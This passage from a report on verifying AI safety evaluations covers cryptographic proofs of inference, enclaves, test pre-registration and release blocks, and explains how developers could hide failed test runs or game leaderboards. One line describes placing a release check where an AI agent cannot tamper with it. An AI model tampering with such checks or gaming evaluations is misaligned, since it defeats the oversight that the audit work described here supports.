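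Proofs have since become much faster. zkLLM, a later system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. At that speed, a safety test with 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take

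1,000 × 1,024 ÷ 110 ≈ 9,300 seconds,

or about 2.6 hours. An outsider could check each proof in about 17 seconds without a GPU.

The proofs still took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. A developer could run such proofs for a safety test but probably not for every customer's request. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens at once, far fewer than a long conversation or an agent's work would need, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

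*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that handles up to 16,384 tokens and proves a whole reply, including the random choices behind it. It takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and works on models with about 30 billion parameters. Unlike FlashProve, it does not keep the weights secret, and they would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

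Both systems prove the behaviour of a modified model that calculates only with whole numbers. Ordinary models use decimals, and the rounding can change which token comes next. Sable's version of the Qwen2.5-32B model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3 percent of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in tests of FlashProve, none of 192 replies from an ordinary model matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. A developer would have to release the whole-number version for the proof to apply exactly to what customers use.

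Anthropic's team used Lean, a proof-checking language, to verify that FlashProve's method is secure, but this guarantee does not cover the faster program that most people would use to check proofs.

A proof also doesn't show when the test was run. A developer that skipped a test in 2028 could run it on the stored weights in 2031 and produce valid proofs. To show that it tested in time, the developer needs a timestamp from before the release.

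| | Timestamped log | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders must trust | The developer's entries and the timestamping service | The chipmaker and usually the cloud provider | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Rules out invented results | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shows when the test ran | No later than the timestamp | Only with a timestamp or public log | Only with a timestamp |
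| Extra computing | Very little | Under 7 percent for a small model on a GPU | 72 to 94 times for FlashProve |
| Reveals attempts made elsewhere | No | No | No |

### Llama 4 and the version on the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high score on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. Meta disclosed in its announcement that the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower when the leaderboard tested it. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

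The score was real, and a perfect log of the test would have confirmed it, but readers took it as evidence about a different model. If the leaderboard had published the hash of the tested weights, anyone could have hashed the downloaded weights and seen within minutes that the two hashes did not match.

A customer cannot do this with a model that runs only on its developer's servers. The customer would need an attestation or a proof with each reply, which the big developers do not yet provide. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented running its models for customers in enclaves. Ticong reports that Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a later design for commercial services, fixes the weights when the developer publishes the model, so that every later proof refers to the same weights.

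If developers did offer proofs, an auditor would need to check only a sample, as South and colleagues suggest. Suppose a provider secretly answers 1 percent of requests with an untested model. An auditor who challenges 300 replies at random would catch at least one with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The provider must not know in advance which replies the auditor will pick.

Hashes can be too strict, because a harmless change to the weights alters the hash as much as a dangerous one. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the model's instructions, safety filters or settings, which can change how it behaves, so a test record should include hashes of these as well.

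### Attempts that nobody records

Suppose a model passes a noisy test with probability 0.2. If its developer runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89 percent.

The developer can then log and timestamp the pass and delete the failures. Every hash and signature would be genuine, but a reader would think the model normally passes a test it fails four times out of five.

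Real tests can be noisy enough for this to matter. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three computer setups, and it gave toxic answers in 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7 percent of cases. They attributed the differences to the random way the model picks its words. If a company's safety framework had required a rate below 2 percent, the model would have failed twice and passed once.

A developer can also test many versions of a model and report the best. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the months before it released Llama 4, and published the top scorer. If the 27 versions had been equally good, with a typical random error of 10 points in each score, the top score would on average have been about 20 points too high.

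Enclaves make failures harder to hide. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave itself publishes the result, so the developer cannot hold back a bad one. But a developer that has the questions can first try versions of its model on an ordinary computer until one passes. In Trask and colleagues' design, whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off before a test produces a result.

### Registering tests in advance

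A legislature could require developers to register each official test in a public log before running it. The entry would contain the planned number of runs, the pass mark, and hashes of the model and the test plan. The developer would then have, say, 30 days to add the results, including failures and crashes. An unfinished entry would be easy to notice, like a missing report on a drug laboratory's list of studies.

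Developers could still practice the test in secret, but it would help them less. If a model passes one time in five, ten secret runs do not improve its 20 percent chance of passing the registered run. The test plan can reduce that chance by requiring more registered runs. If the model had to pass at least 8 of 15, its chance would fall to about 0.4 percent.

This works only if the developer cannot control the randomness. A computer generates a model's random choices from a starting number, the seed, so before registering the test, a developer could search for a seed that produces a pass. The regulator should therefore supply the seed after the developer registers the test. Solberg builds a similar safeguard into *Sable*, where the seed depends on a number from the customer.

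The developer could also train the model on the test questions. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. Keeping the questions secret, as in the Gemini test, prevents this. It also lets the evaluator count the attempts, because the developer cannot run the test without the evaluator's approval.

Engineers test a model hundreds of times while they build it, often just to find faults. A registration rule that made them publish every failure might discourage them from looking. The rule could instead cover only the tests that a developer uses to justify a release, and the developer could keep the others in an internal log that investigators can request.

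### Blocking a release without a logged test

A company can also set up its release software to refuse any model that lacks a completed test. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes that a computer first check that all the required evidence is present and matches its hashes. If something is missing, the computer denies permission or refers the case to a person. Kainan and Hershman suggest a similar check for software written by AI agents. Their check runs on the company's release platform, not on the computer where the agent works, so that the agent cannot tamper with it. They have not reported how it performs in practice.

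A developer could no longer skip a test just by forgetting it. Someone would have to bypass the block or forge a record, and an investigator who proved either act would have good evidence of intent.

The main weakness is that the developer usually controls the block. An administrator could switch it off or send the model to customers by another route. A small trial like Microsoft's in India might never pass through the normal release software. Companies also need a way to make exceptions, because delaying an urgent security fix for three weeks of tests could do more harm than good. Each exception should go into a public log with the name of the person who approved it and a deadline for the missing test.

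An outsider could control the block instead. A regulator might hold a digital key that the model needs to run in its enclave, or a cloud company might refuse to host a model whose hash is not in the public log. However, cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft would have a conflict of interest because they also develop models. For a model with public weights, the block can work only before the first download. After that, users can only compare the hash of their copy with the one in the test record.

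The block should lift only when every registered run on that exact version of the model has a result and the results together meet the pass mark. If one passing test were enough, developers would have an incentive to repeat the test until the model passed.
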